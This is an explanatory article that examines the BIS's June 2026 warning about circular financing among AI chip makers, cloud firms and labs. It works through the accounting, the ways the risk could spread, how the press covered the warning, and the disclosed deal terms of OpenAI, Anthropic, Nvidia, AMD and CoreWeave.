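# Circular financing among AI firms as a systemic risk: the BIS warning of June 2026 and the evidence for it

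## What circular financing is and how it can make demand look larger

In circular financing, a supplier or customer invests in a firm with which it also trades, and some of the money returns to the investor as revenue. In the artificial intelligence (AI) industry, a company that makes AI chips or rents out computing power typically buys shares in a developer of AI models, and the developer buys the company's chips or rents its machines. On 28 June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) warned that a collapse in AI investment could spread through credit markets. It listed circular financing as one of the practices that worsen this danger, because outsiders can see so little of the terms.

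The BIS, founded in 1930, is owned by 63 central banks, whose countries account for about 95% of world GDP. Its stated mission is to support central banks in their pursuit of monetary and financial stability, and to act as a bank for them. It has no authority over AI companies. The June warning appears in the BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), the opening chapter of the Annual Economic Report, which the BIS issues in its own name. BIS economists also write bulletins and working papers, which carry only their authors' views.

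### Who sells what to whom

Gambacorta and Shreeti's *The AI supply chain* divides the industry into five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT) and applications. Circular financing mostly involves companies that sell hardware, computing power and models.

Chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD sell the processors (GPUs) that run AI models. Their biggest customers are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. BIS staff count Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle among them. Hyperscalers fill data centres with chips, use some of the computing power themselves and may rent out the rest. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies that rent out computing power built mainly for AI. AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, use computing power to develop and run large models, and charge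 businesses and the public for access. Capital expenditure, or capex, is what any of these companies spends on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres.

AI labs pay cloud companies for computing power, and cloud companies pay chipmakers for hardware. The economics writer Noah Smith gave a simple example in an autumn 2025 essay that Asia Times republished, in which OpenAI pays Microsoft for computing power and Microsoft pays Nvidia for the hardware that produces it. Suppliers often invest in their customers as well. The German broadcaster DW traces this pattern to Microsoft's $10bn investment in OpenAI, which became a key customer of Microsoft's cloud business. Amazon and Alphabet later invested in Anthropic, which uses both companies' cloud services. Labs often make purchase commitments, which are contracts or announced plans to buy chips or computing power over several years. Only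 some of these commitments are binding, so the announced totals are a poor guide to what buyers must pay.

### Vendor financing, arm's-length money and fraud

Arm's-length financing is money from investors or lenders that have no trading relationship with the firm they fund. For example, a pension fund that buys shares in a lab loses its money if the lab does badly, but it sells the lab no chips, so none of its sales depend on the investment.

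Vendor financing means that a seller lends to its customer, or invests in it, so that the customer can buy. Smith's Asia Times essay gives the example of General Motors, which has a finance division that lends people money to buy its cars. Hardly anyone objects, since people want the cars. The supplier may even be the best-placed lender. *Circular relationships among AI firms*, a BIS staff bulletin (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), points out that a supplier can observe how heavily a customer uses its products and how fast the customer's business is growing, which is harder for a bank to find out. Smith also argued that Nvidia, as the world's most valuable listed company, could raise money cheaply far more easily than OpenAI, and that it made sense for the financially stronger company to support the weaker one.

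A chip maker's investment in a lab that buys its chips is both vendor financing and circular financing. Circular financing is the wider term because it also covers customers that invest in their suppliers. Studies define it differently. Frost and colleagues, for instance, include any investor and target that also traded with each other within the same five years, whether or not one deal included both the investment and the trade. The comparison with car loans is fair, but it leaves out two differences. A car lender is owed a fixed sum and can repossess the car, whereas a shareholder is owed no fixed sum and is paid last if the company goes bankrupt, in return for a share of the gains if it does well. Drivers also normally repay their loans from wages earned outside the car industry, while a lab has to earn the money by selling AI.

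Round-tripping is fraud. The AI Now Institute's *Investigate Circular Spending Deals Across the AI Supply Chain* repeats a common definition of it as sham trades without economic substance that companies design to inflate their reported results. In one case from the dotcom years, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the property-listings company Homestore paid vendors inflated prices for goods and services. The vendors used the money to buy advertising from two media companies, which then bought advertising from Homestore, so Homestore recorded its own cash as revenue.

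The other case shows that round-tripping can occur even when the seller delivers what it sold. In its complaint against Time Warner, formerly AOL Time Warner, the SEC (2005) alleged that the company had given customers the means to buy online advertisements they would not otherwise have bought, then documented the funding and the purchases as separate, independent deals. The company did deliver advertisements, but mostly in leftover space that the customers had little power to choose. The customers seldom complained, since they were not really paying. Time Warner settled without admitting or denying the allegations, paid a $300m penalty and agreed to cut about $500m from its past advertising revenue. According to the SEC, the deals were fraudulent because the buyers had no real wish for the advertisements and the seller hid where the money came from.

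The well-known AI deals look different on both counts, since the companies announced them publicly and the labs want the chips. Female Invest's *Nvidia's chips may be novel, but its 'circular financing' isn't* rejects the word "circular" in favour of "back to back", arguing that the lab does not necessarily spend the investment on chips, and that where it does, the supplier gives nothing away and still holds a stake. That is a good answer to the charge of fraud, but it does not settle how many chips the lab would have bought without the supplier's money. Analysts at Morningstar think it plausible that Nvidia could push extra chips onto a customer it funds in order to reach a quarterly revenue target. Such a sale would exaggerate demand even though the chips were real.

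### One investment through the accounts

In a hypothetical example, a chip maker pays $10bn for new shares in an AI lab. The lab spends all of it on the chip maker's chips, which cost $2.5bn to make. The example leaves out tax, salaries and research.

The chip maker books $10bn of revenue and, after subtracting the $2.5bn cost of the chips, $7.5bn of gross profit. The $10bn it spent on the lab's shares came back as payment for the chips, so no outside money came in, and its cash is down by the $2.5bn it spent making them. In effect, it has swapped chips that cost $2.5bn for shares it values at $10bn, so its gross profit is held entirely in the lab's shares.

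A careful investor would look at cash as well as profit, and Smith doubted that enough people would neglect to do so for it to matter much. But the investor would have to combine two figures, because companies report cash from operations separately from cash that they invest. The chip maker would report an inflow of $7.5bn from operations and an outflow of $10bn for the shares under investments, which together give the fall of $2.5bn.

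The chip maker books all its revenue from the sale at once, while the lab records the chips as a $10bn asset and spreads the cost over the years it expects to use them. Over five years, that is $2bn a year. In the first year, the two companies together therefore appear to have made a large profit. If they were a single company, its accountants would cancel the sale, book no revenue, and record the chips at their original cost of $2.5bn.

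Accounting rules limit this. Deloitte's *Consideration Payable to a Customer* explains that under the US revenue standard, money a seller pays to its own customer generally reduces the seller's revenue. An exception covers payments for something of value that the seller receives in return, up to its fair value. PwC's guidance on goods and services bought from a customer treats any excess as a discount to the customer. If the seller cannot work out the fair value of what it received, it must deduct the entire payment from revenue. By the same reasoning, a chip maker that paid $10bn for shares worth $8bn should book only $8bn of revenue. The example therefore assumes that $10bn was a fair price. For an unlisted lab, the best evidence of a fair price is usually its latest funding round, in which the chip maker may have been one of the largest buyers.

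If investors in a later funding round value the lab at twice the old price, the chip maker can add a further $10bn to its profit without selling a chip or receiving any cash. ProMarket, an economics publication, found that a similar revaluation of Amazon's stake in Anthropic accounted for $16.8bn of Amazon's net income in one quarter.

Suppose the lab then fails before it has earned anything. Its shares become worthless and the chip maker writes off $10bn. After the earlier profit of $7.5bn, the chip maker's overall loss is $2.5bn, which is what the chips cost to make. The bigger problem is that it also loses the lab's future orders. If the lab had planned to spend another $10bn every year, investors may have treated the $7.5bn as a yearly profit. At a price of twenty times yearly profit, they would have added $150bn to the chip maker's market value because of one customer that had paid only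 with the chip maker's own money.

If an outside fund had supplied the original $10bn, the chip maker would have lost the future orders but kept $7.5bn in cash. A supplier with a stake loses both a customer and an investment, which is the double blow Smith described. He doubted that this would matter much in a general AI crash, which would ruin Nvidia's sales with or without the stakes. He also saw a possible benefit, because a supplier that builds up new customers by investing in several labs depends less on any one of them. That benefit holds if one lab fails and its rivals take over its users, but not if all the labs disappoint at once. Smith still concluded that the deals leave the system more exposed to an AI crash.

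### When a quarter of the money is circular

Real labs have other sources of money. Suppose the lab now buys $40bn of chips. The chip maker still invests $10bn, and the other $30bn comes from the lab's customers and outside investors. The chips cost $10bn to make, at the same margin as before.

| $bn | $10bn of chips, all with the chip maker's money | $10bn of chips, all with outside money | $40bn of chips, $10bn with the chip maker's money |
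|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Gross profit | 7.5 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Change in cash | −2.5 | +7.5 | +20 |
| Stake in the lab | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Overall gain or loss if the lab then fails | −2.5 | +7.5 | +20 |

A quarter of the $40bn in purchases is circular. The remaining $30bn is as real as any other sale, because it came from people outside the arrangement. The chip maker is $20bn richer in cash, which it keeps even if the lab fails the following week. A headline that treats the full $40bn as circular overstates the circular amount by $30bn.

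The one-quarter figure is only a rough measure of how much the chip maker's money mattered. It may be too high, because a lab with plenty of willing investors might have bought the same chips anyway, in which case the chip maker's $10bn in effect paid for something else, such as staff. It may also be too low, because a supplier's stake can attract other funding. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's stakes can let companies such as OpenAI and CoreWeave borrow for data centres at much lower interest rates, and quoted an analyst, Jay Goldberg, who likened this to parents co-signing a mortgage. If the outside lenders in the example lent only because the chip maker had invested, then more than $10bn of the purchases depended on its decision.

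### Who pays in the end

Outside money is real, but it may not last. Suppose $12bn of the $30bn came from people and businesses that use the lab's models, and $18bn from investors. The investors want their $18bn back with a profit, and the lab can repay them only from what users pay later. Whether the funding is circular or arm's-length, the arrangement works only if end users eventually pay enough to cover the cost of the computing power.

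Chips bought for $40bn and used for five years cost $8bn a year. If users keep paying $12bn a year, and electricity, staff and everything else cost $3bn, the lab has $1bn a year left over, and the chip maker's investment was a sensible way to get a good customer started. If users pay $6bn, the lab loses $5bn a year and can continue only while someone covers the loss. Neither result depends on where the first $10bn came from. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) reached a similar view of the whole sector in *Financing the AI boom*, another BIS staff bulletin. They judged the risks to financial stability moderate, but thought the boom could last only if AI firms met high earnings expectations.

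Circular financing can delay the discovery that a product has too few paying users. Sales are normally good evidence that somebody further along the chain has found a use for a product, but they are weaker evidence when the seller has funded the buyer. The CFA Institute describes this happening in the telecoms boom, when suppliers' sales looked strong although much of the demand came from their own financing and too little from customers who brought in revenue.

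Even payments from end users need careful interpretation. Smith noted that start-ups that sell mainly to other start-ups can accidentally and legally produce something like round-tripping. If a young software company pays a lab with money raised from investors keen on AI, the lab has a paying customer, but the money was still not earned outside the boom.

### How a sector's losses become a systemic risk

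Systemic risk is the risk that losses in one part of the financial system disrupt the whole of it and harm the wider economy. Investors can lose a great deal without creating this risk, and when their losses do spread, the cause is usually debt. If an AI lab fails, a neocloud that borrowed to build a data centre for it still owes its lenders the full sum. Much of this borrowing goes through special purpose vehicles (SPVs), separate companies that own an asset and borrow against it, often outside the balance sheet of the company that set them up. A growing part of the money is private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets. These funds are non-bank financial intermediaries (NBFIs), a group that also includes hedge funds and insurers. Banks can still be exposed to NBFI losses because, as BIS staff note, they provide funding lines to the SPVs.

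The losses then spread because many lenders hold claims on the same few companies and the same kind of asset. Chicago Policy Review's *The Fragile Foundations of the AI Economy* (2026) describes how this happens with loans secured on chips. When chip prices fall and the chips no longer cover the loan, the lender demands early repayment. The borrower sells chips to raise the money, which lowers prices further and puts the next borrower in the same position. If a borrower may also have promised the same asset to more than one lender (double pledging), no lender can be sure how much it would recover, so lenders are likely to pull back from sound borrowers as well as weak ones. The credit default swap (CDS) spread, the yearly price of insuring a borrower's debt against default, reflects some of this fear. Losses can also spread through a supplier's stake in its customer. The BIS points out that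 when a firm's value falls, the cushion between its assets and its debts gets thinner and default becomes more likely. A chip maker that has to write off $10bn of a lab's shares loses that much of its cushion just as the lab's orders stop, so its own lenders have reason to worry even if they never lent to the lab.

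## What the BIS report says about an AI financing collapse

The BIS thinks an AI bust could harm the whole financial system because so many people outside the AI industry now depend on AI spending. Suppliers have borrowed on the expectation that the spending will continue. Households hold more shares than they used to, so a fall in AI companies' share prices would make them poorer, and lenders frightened by such a fall might refuse to lend to companies that have nothing to do with AI. Circular financing has a smaller part in this argument, as the main example of private deals that outsiders cannot see into. This lack of transparency would make the other weaknesses more dangerous.

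### Where AI and circular financing come into the report

Most of the BIS chapter reviews a year in which the world economy coped surprisingly well with higher US tariffs, until a war in Iran began in late February 2026 and the Strait of Hormuz closed to oil tankers. AI helped sustain growth. By some estimates, AI-related investment added about one percentage point to US growth in 2025, and optimism about AI kept share prices high and borrowing cheap.

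The BIS then names four "pressure points": persistent inflation, the sustainability of AI investment, financial vulnerabilities and weak public finances. The part on AI investment explains why the boom might end. Circular financing comes up only in the part on financial vulnerabilities, which explains how the damage could spread, so the BIS does not present it as a cause of the bust. However, according to the notes to one graph, the BIS's economic model of the investment race includes circular deals, and its bad scenario assumes that some of them break up.

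The BIS describes circular financing in one sentence of a paragraph on opacity. The paragraph opens by claiming that opacity "compounds these vulnerabilities", meaning the heavy borrowing by hyperscalers, AI labs and the engineering firms that build data centres. It then describes two kinds of private arrangement. In circular financing, chip makers and hyperscalers invest in labs or neoclouds that are also their customers. In the other arrangement, outside companies build data centres and lease them to hyperscalers on long contracts with exit clauses. If a hyperscaler used such a clause, it would stop paying rent, but the building's owner would still owe its lenders.

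The BIS adds that the terms of "such deals" are "typically poorly disclosed" and that the same asset may be pledged more than once. It doesn't make clear whether "such deals" covers both arrangements or only the leases. Double pledging is easier to picture with a data centre, because lenders often accept a building or its rent as security, but a stake in a lab could also be used as security. The BIS gives no example of double pledging with either kind of asset and no estimate of how often it happens.

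At the end of the paragraph, the BIS says that these arrangements make up "a sizeable share" of the sector's financing and future revenue, and it illustrates this with a graph of announced commitments. In the note under the graph, the BIS writes that the deals send capital back to the investors as revenue. This is the closest the BIS comes to the idea that circular deals inflate demand. It does not say that labs would have bought less without the money or that the revenue misleads shareholders, which is what critics of the deals usually mean.

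The BIS returns to circular financing near the end of the chapter, in a passage on prudential policy (the rules that keep banks and other financial firms sound). It says AI financing has become "more concentrated and circular", mentions this alongside the growth of private credit and the larger role of hedge funds in government bond markets, and warns that such links could amplify stress. It also recommends better data on lending outside banks, since authorities "cannot respond to risks they cannot see". That remark is about private credit in particular, but it is the chapter's clearest reason for treating secrecy itself as a danger.

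The BIS gave circular financing little prominence in its summaries of the report. The report's editorial, *From resilience to robustness?* (BIS, 2026), mentions increasingly opaque AI financing but does not use the word "circular". The press release, *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline* (BIS, 2026), refers only to "complex interactions within the AI supply chain". It quotes two senior officials on government debt and the need for governments and central banks to act now, but neither mentions AI. Pablo Hernández de Cos, the BIS's general manager, was more direct when he presented the report on the day of its release. In *Strengthening foundations for the future* (2026), he listed "opaque and circular financing structures", along with debt and private credit, as signs that the financial system could amplify a shock.

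### From disappointing returns to a credit freeze

The steps below put the BIS's argument in order, from a disappointment in AI to a wider crisis, though the BIS does not present it as a list.

| Step | What the BIS offers in support |
|---|---|
| AI earns less than its investors expected | Data on spending and a model of over-investment, but no forecast of returns |
| Investors and lenders withdraw financing | Argument, and an assumption in the model |
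| Hyperscalers cut capex | Precedent: four earlier investment booms |
| Suppliers struggle to service their debts | Data on borrowing; argument for the link to lost orders |
| Share prices fall and households spend less | Data on share prices and ownership, but no estimate of the fall in spending |
| Lenders demand more interest from companies in general | Data on shares and bonds since 1997, and two precedents |
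| Lending to companies freezes | The same two precedents, data on private credit, and argument |

The BIS expects the five largest hyperscalers to spend more than $1tn on AI capex over 2025 and 2026. This is more than their earnings and spare cash can easily support, so some have borrowed. It suggests that they spend so much partly because they believe only a few companies will dominate the market. Shortages of electricity and advanced chips may push them to spend even more. Companies sign long contracts to secure capacity, and they remain bound by them if customers fail to appear.

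None of this shows that returns will disappoint. The BIS cites studies of individual tasks in which people using AI often saved 20% to 50% of their time. Estimated productivity gains for the whole economy are much smaller, at less than 1% a year. Neither figure measures how much customers will pay for AI or which companies will receive the money. The BIS's model does not test whether returns will disappoint either, because its bad scenario assumes a 50% drop in productivity.

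The BIS argues that if returns disappoint, financing could dry up suddenly and investment could stay low for years. It offers no data on how quickly investors would leave. Hyperscalers borrow to add to their own cash, so they could probably keep building for a while after lenders became cautious. Labs that depend on new investors would have less time. As evidence that investment could collapse, the BIS cites the canal and railway manias of the 19th century, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dotcom boom, which all ended in recession. These cases show that such a bust can happen, but they are a poor guide to how often it does, because the BIS did not count the technologies that attracted heavy investment and had no crash.

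A fall in capex would hit suppliers next. The BIS says that engineering and construction contractors have comparatively weak finances, and that many borrowers along the supply chain could struggle to replace lost revenue and service their debts. This seems likely enough for any company that borrowed to serve one group of customers. The BIS cites the CDS spreads of AI firms, which had begun to widen somewhat, as a sign that investors have noticed. But it tracked 14 large firms with sound credit ratings, such as Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, and did not include the contractors, whose weakness worries it most.

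The damage would spread beyond the AI industry through share prices. The BIS calculated from the largest companies' share prices that investors must expect earnings to grow much faster than they had recently, and often faster than even the rapid growth some technology companies had achieved. Investors were also receiving less reward for taking risk than before the pandemic.

The BIS thinks a crash would now hurt households more than in the past. The value of US households' shares relative to their income has more than doubled since 2010, and shares make up more of their wealth than they did at the end of 1998, during the dotcom boom. People tend to spend less when they feel poorer, so a crash could reduce sales even at companies that neither make nor use AI. It would also affect investors abroad, because US companies account for about 64% of the MSCI Global index, which tracks share prices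 around the world, and funds that copy the index hold US shares in roughly that proportion. The 64% includes US banks, oil companies and supermarkets, so it does not measure how much of the world's savings depends on AI. The BIS does not estimate how far share prices might fall or how much less households would spend.

The BIS compared monthly returns on the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, with changes in corporate bond spreads, the extra interest that companies pay above a nearly risk-free rate. Between January 1997 and May 2026, spreads tended to rise in months when shares fell, especially for companies with weak credit ratings. One reason is that when a company's value falls, it has less to cover its debts. Another is that bad economic news hurts shares and bonds at the same time, in which case the fall in shares did not cause the rise in spreads. The correlation cannot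 separate the two explanations, but under either one, a company that has to borrow when spreads are up pays more above the risk-free rate.

A lending freeze is worse than a rise in interest rates, because some companies cannot borrow at any rate they could afford. The BIS considers private credit a weak point. Direct lending funds, the largest lenders in that market, have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology companies in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. Individual investors in some funds have been asking for their money back, and a few funds sold assets to pay them even though their contracts did not require it. Banks and insurers have ties to these funds, and smaller companies increasingly borrow from them. Because those smaller companies create many jobs, the BIS expects that a credit crunch would reach the wider economy.

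The evidence is stronger for the funds' fragility than for their exposure to AI. The withdrawals began without any AI bust, which suggests that the funds are vulnerable to many kinds of bad news. The 15% figure also combines AI with the rest of information technology. It would include a loan to a payroll software maker, which might suffer more if AI does well than if it fails.

The BIS does not say at which step circular financing would do its harm, or estimate how much it would add to the losses. Circular financing would probably matter most when suppliers struggle to service their debts, since a supplier with a stake in its customer loses both as a seller and as an investor, and when lenders set interest rates without knowing the terms of the deals. Every step in the table could happen even if all the money in AI had come from arm's-length investors, so evidence that circular deals are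 few or harmless would weaken only one part of the BIS's warning.

### The comparison with 2008 and March 2020

The BIS acknowledges that large simultaneous falls in shares and bonds are rare, and gives two precedents, the global financial crisis and the "dash for cash" of March 2020. In the chapter's most widely reported sentence, it writes that a repricing of risk has "the potential to be similarly disruptive" by causing a freeze in corporate credit. An AI bust or higher interest rates could set off such a repricing.

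The two precedents were very different. In the 2008 crisis, mortgage losses brought down or crippled large banks, and many economies took years to recover. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, investors rushed to sell even US government bonds to raise cash. Central banks intervened on a huge scale within weeks, and companies could soon borrow again. An event "similarly disruptive" to both could therefore mean a few weeks of market turmoil or a long slump in lending. The graph beside the passage plots monthly changes and labels October 2008 and March 2020, so it compares how sharply markets moved in a single month, not how much harm each crisis did overall.

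The BIS also gives no probability for an AI bust or for the credit freeze that might follow. It did estimate probabilities elsewhere in the same report. In an estimate Hernández de Cos presented for the US government bond market, stress on the scale of the 2008 crisis within the next three months was about ten times more likely when public debt was very high than when it was very low. Economists have decades of data on government debt and market stress, but only a few years of data on AI finance, where many of the contracts are private. The evidence probably didn't support wording stronger than "has the potential to be".

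### How the warning changed in the press

Some outlets kept close to the BIS's wording. The chapter fully supports PYMNTS's headline, *BIS Warns That AI Spending May Not Be Sustainable* (2026). Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* explains the parallels with canals and railways, suppliers' debts and the strain in private credit, and mentions opaque financing without comparing it to 2008.

Other coverage made the claim stronger. Crosman (2026), in *AI boom could cause the next economic crash, BIS warns*, kept the word "could" but presented AI as the likely cause, whereas the BIS had named several dangers without ranking their likelihood. The Fortune article *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* (Lichtenberg, 2026) had a headline in which the BIS "sees" the AI boom "headed for a reckoning", although the BIS made no forecast. Later in the article,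 Lichtenberg noted that the BIS had stopped short of calling the boom a bubble.

The comparison with 2008 changed the most in news coverage. The full headline of The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026) adds "as hard as the 2008 financial crisis". The article quotes the phrase "similarly disruptive" but leaves out March 2020, the less frightening of the two precedents. Its subheading also links the risk of double pledging to chip makers' stakes in labs, although the BIS mentioned that risk straight after describing data centre leases. The article quotes Hernández de Cos, but on inflation.

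A Chinese article by 张, *国际清算银行：AI泡沫与“循环融资”崩塌，或成全球金融体系最大风险之一*, went further still. Its headline says that the collapse of the AI bubble and of circular financing may become one of the greatest risks to the global financial system. The BIS did not rank circular financing among the greatest risks or include it in its four pressure points. 张's summary adds that a reversal could set off a credit tsunami on the scale of 2008. The article then presents the comparison with 2008 in quotation marks, as the report's own words, and again omits March 2020. It accurately describes how circular financing works, which may have made the rest more convincing.

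The word "systemic" also comes more from the coverage than from the BIS. In its passages on AI finance, the BIS writes that "financial stability could also be at risk", and it describes effects on banks, households and employment that fit the usual meaning of systemic risk. The label is fair for the scenario as a whole, but calling circular financing alone a systemic risk goes further than the BIS did.

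### What BIS officials added

The claim that an AI crash would be unusually fast comes from an interview that Zhang Tao, the BIS's chief representative for Asia and the Pacific, gave to the South China Morning Post. As Wu (2026) reported in *How AI boom exposes investors to risk*, Zhang said that a correction could be "much faster than previous banking crisis episodes" because the financial system is so interconnected and its weaknesses could interact. Wu also attributed a similar claim to the BIS report itself. The closest statement in the report is in the editorial, where the BIS writes that the tension between investors' optimism and the economic risks "could unwind abruptly", but does not compare this with banking crises.

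Zhang gave no figures, and the argument from speed applies better to shares and bonds than to private credit. Shares and bonds can lose a large part of their value in days, whereas a bank's bad loans come to light over months as borrowers miss payments. Private credit moves more slowly than shares and bonds because the loans seldom change hands, so nobody has to record a daily market price, and many funds can limit withdrawals. An AI bust might therefore begin with a sudden fall in share prices and continue with credit losses that emerge over a year or more. Wu also wrote that AI funding increasingly passes through hedge funds, but the BIS's concern about hedge funds in Chapter I is their large borrowing to trade government bonds.

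Hernández de Cos may have gone further than the report on over-investment. In his speech of 28 June, he described it as a risk that arises as each company tries to outspend its rivals. 金融界's *BIS警告：AI投资热潮或酿系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, quotes him as saying that the race for market share may already have caused too much investment. The quotation is a translation, so his original wording may have been weaker or stronger.

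Hernández de Cos (2026) returned to the subject in Mumbai on 10 September. In *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability*, he said that circular financing links companies in ways that are "difficult to observe and, at times, difficult to value". This adds the problem of valuation to the chapter's main criticism, which was poor disclosure. Even if a chip maker published every term of its deal with a lab, its lenders would still have to guess what a stake in an unlisted, loss-making company was worth.

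In the September speech, Hernández de Cos also extended the warning to countries that supply the AI industry. In South Korea, five companies earned about 43% of the country's export income in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27% two years earlier. He warned that such windfalls could feed asset bubbles in exporting countries, which would create another way for a downturn in AI to spread to the world economy. He said a correction could do more damage than earlier ones, chiefly because households own more shares. But he added, "I do not say that this is where the AI boom must lead", and asked only for "some caution".

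## Evidence from company filings: the main deals and their terms

The BIS complained that companies disclose little about the terms of AI financing deals. Anthropic disclosed much more on 26 October 2026, when it published its S-1, the document US companies must file before they first sell shares to the public. The S-1 describes Anthropic's contracts with the companies that both fund and supply it. OpenAI has published nothing similar, so outsiders have to piece together the terms of its deals from announcements and its suppliers' filings.

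In the best-known deals, suppliers have paid the labs much less than the amounts reported in headlines, and only a small fraction of what the labs have promised to spend. The labs' spending commitments are the bigger concern, because a few cloud companies now rely on two loss-making labs for a large part of their future sales.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019. By the end of September 2025 it had paid $11.6bn of the $13bn it had committed, according to its quarterly report. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, which left Microsoft with a stake of about 27% that it valued at roughly $135bn. As part of the restructuring, OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250bn of computing power from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing orders. OpenAI has since signed very large contracts with Amazon.

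Microsoft's $13bn is about 5% of the $250bn, so OpenAI will have to find nearly all the money elsewhere. The $135bn is an estimate of what the stake was worth, and nobody paid that sum.

It is unclear how binding the $250bn commitment is. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which draws on a market newsletter's tracker of computing contracts, still counted the full sum in November 2026 but found no public document giving its cancellation terms. Microsoft still depends on the commitment. In January 2026 the company reported about $625bn of contracted future revenue from business customers and attributed about 45% to OpenAI.

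### Nvidia and OpenAI

On 22 September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced the deal that made circular financing famous, a letter of intent under which OpenAI would install at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. (The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Nvidia would invest up to $100bn as each gigawatt came into use. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had said a month earlier that Nvidia earned about $35bn from a gigawatt of data centre. At that rate, OpenAI would have bought $350bn of Nvidia systems for ten gigawatts, and Nvidia would have funded up to 29% of that.

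The letter was not binding, and Nvidia warned in its next quarterly filing that the two companies might never reach a final agreement. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a different arrangement, in which Nvidia would buy $30bn of OpenAI shares as part of a larger funding round. Huang said the following month that Nvidia would probably not invest the full $100bn. Articles that still include the $100bn in their totals for circular deals are counting money that Nvidia was never obliged to invest.

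The smaller deal also removed the link between each payment and each gigawatt, the feature that most resembled a rebate. But $30bn is still a large investment in a customer. Nvidia's purchases of other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026 were nearly twelve times those of a year earlier, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). If Nvidia has paid OpenAI the full $30bn, that stake accounts for about half of the $58.1bn.

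### AMD and OpenAI

AMD, Nvidia's main rival, gave OpenAI a warrant instead of cash in a deal announced on 6 October 2025. The warrant lets OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. In return, OpenAI plans to install six gigawatts of AMD chips, starting with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026.

OpenAI receives the right in stages. The first stage depends on AMD delivering the first gigawatt, and later stages depend on OpenAI buying more, up to the full six. AMD's share price must also reach set targets, rising to $600 for the last stage, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial milestones. At $600 a share, the whole warrant would be worth $96bn. OpenAI could sell the shares to pay for chips. AMD's shareholders would then in effect have paid for part of AMD's sales by accepting a smaller share of the company.

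This arrangement is safer for AMD than buying a stake in OpenAI. If OpenAI stops buying from AMD, it earns no more shares, and AMD has no investment to write off. For OpenAI, it is a less dependable source of funding, because a crash in AI shares would put the price targets out of reach just when other funding was becoming scarce.

AMD's accounts will probably show only part of the warrant's cost. Under the US rule on payments to customers, AMD should deduct the warrant's value from its revenue, but it measures that value as of the date of the agreement. If the share price later triples, shareholders bear the extra cost, and reported revenue does not fall further.

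### Anthropic with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia

According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a timeline of the company's funding, Microsoft agreed on 18 November 2025 to invest up to $5bn in Anthropic and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10bn, while Anthropic committed to buy $30bn of computing power from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Azure runs much of that capacity on Nvidia chips, so Nvidia's money can return to it through Microsoft even if Anthropic buys no chips itself. Microsoft and Nvidia paid "a portion" of the promised sums in a February 2026 funding round.

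The commitment to Azure has since grown. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports the current minimums from the amended S-1, which Anthropic filed on 2 November. Anthropic must spend at least $44.9bn with Microsoft by mid-2033, $121.3bn with Google by July 2033 and $110bn with Amazon by April 2036. It owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity, and it must pay Google and Amazon the difference if it spends less than their minimums.

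Anthropic can end any of the three contracts if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. It can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. This could matter because Microsoft told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from others was running late.

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) also describes money going to Anthropic from Google, one of its computing suppliers. Google bought about $10bn of Anthropic shares under an agreement signed in March 2026. Anthropic can ask for up to $20bn more by the end of 2030 if it meets revenue targets and conditions in certain contracts with other computing suppliers. It had drawn none of this by the end of June. Google can delay part of the money if Anthropic misses the revenue targets, and the available sum falls by up to $10bn if Google buys shares alongside the public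 offering.

Amazon bought about $5bn of shares under an agreement signed in April. When the companies announced it, they mentioned up to $20bn more, but the S-1 describes up to $15bn, available in steps of $5bn. Each step depends on milestones for computing capacity under Anthropic's commercial agreements with Amazon. This is the clearest case in the filing of an investor tying its money to its own sales, because Amazon invests more as Anthropic takes on more of its capacity.

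Amazon also holds $6.2bn of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. These would have converted into shares, but that would have pushed Amazon's stake above a 12% limit. When the loans fall due, Amazon can choose to deduct the money from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. The loans could therefore be repaid with no cash changing hands, and an outsider who looked only at payments between the two companies would miss the repayment.

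The investors have little formal control over Anthropic. Google's limit is 14.99%, although Google and Amazon can each waive their own limit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". But a supplier hardly needs votes to influence a company that cannot operate without its machines. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, noted Anthropic's warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with it and could put their own computing needs first.

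### Nvidia and CoreWeave

CoreWeave buys Nvidia's chips and rents out their computing power to customers such as Microsoft and OpenAI. Nvidia has owned part of the company since 2023 and bought another $2bn of shares in January 2026. Until April 2032, Nvidia must also buy computing capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell to other customers, under an order with an initial value of $6.3bn that CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025.

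When demand for computing power is strong, this promise costs Nvidia nothing and makes lenders more willing to fund CoreWeave's purchases of Nvidia chips. Nvidia would have to pay when demand was weak, which is also when its chip sales would be falling. Unlike a share purchase, where the investor can lose only the money it has already spent, a promise like this one could require Nvidia to spend more cash during a downturn.

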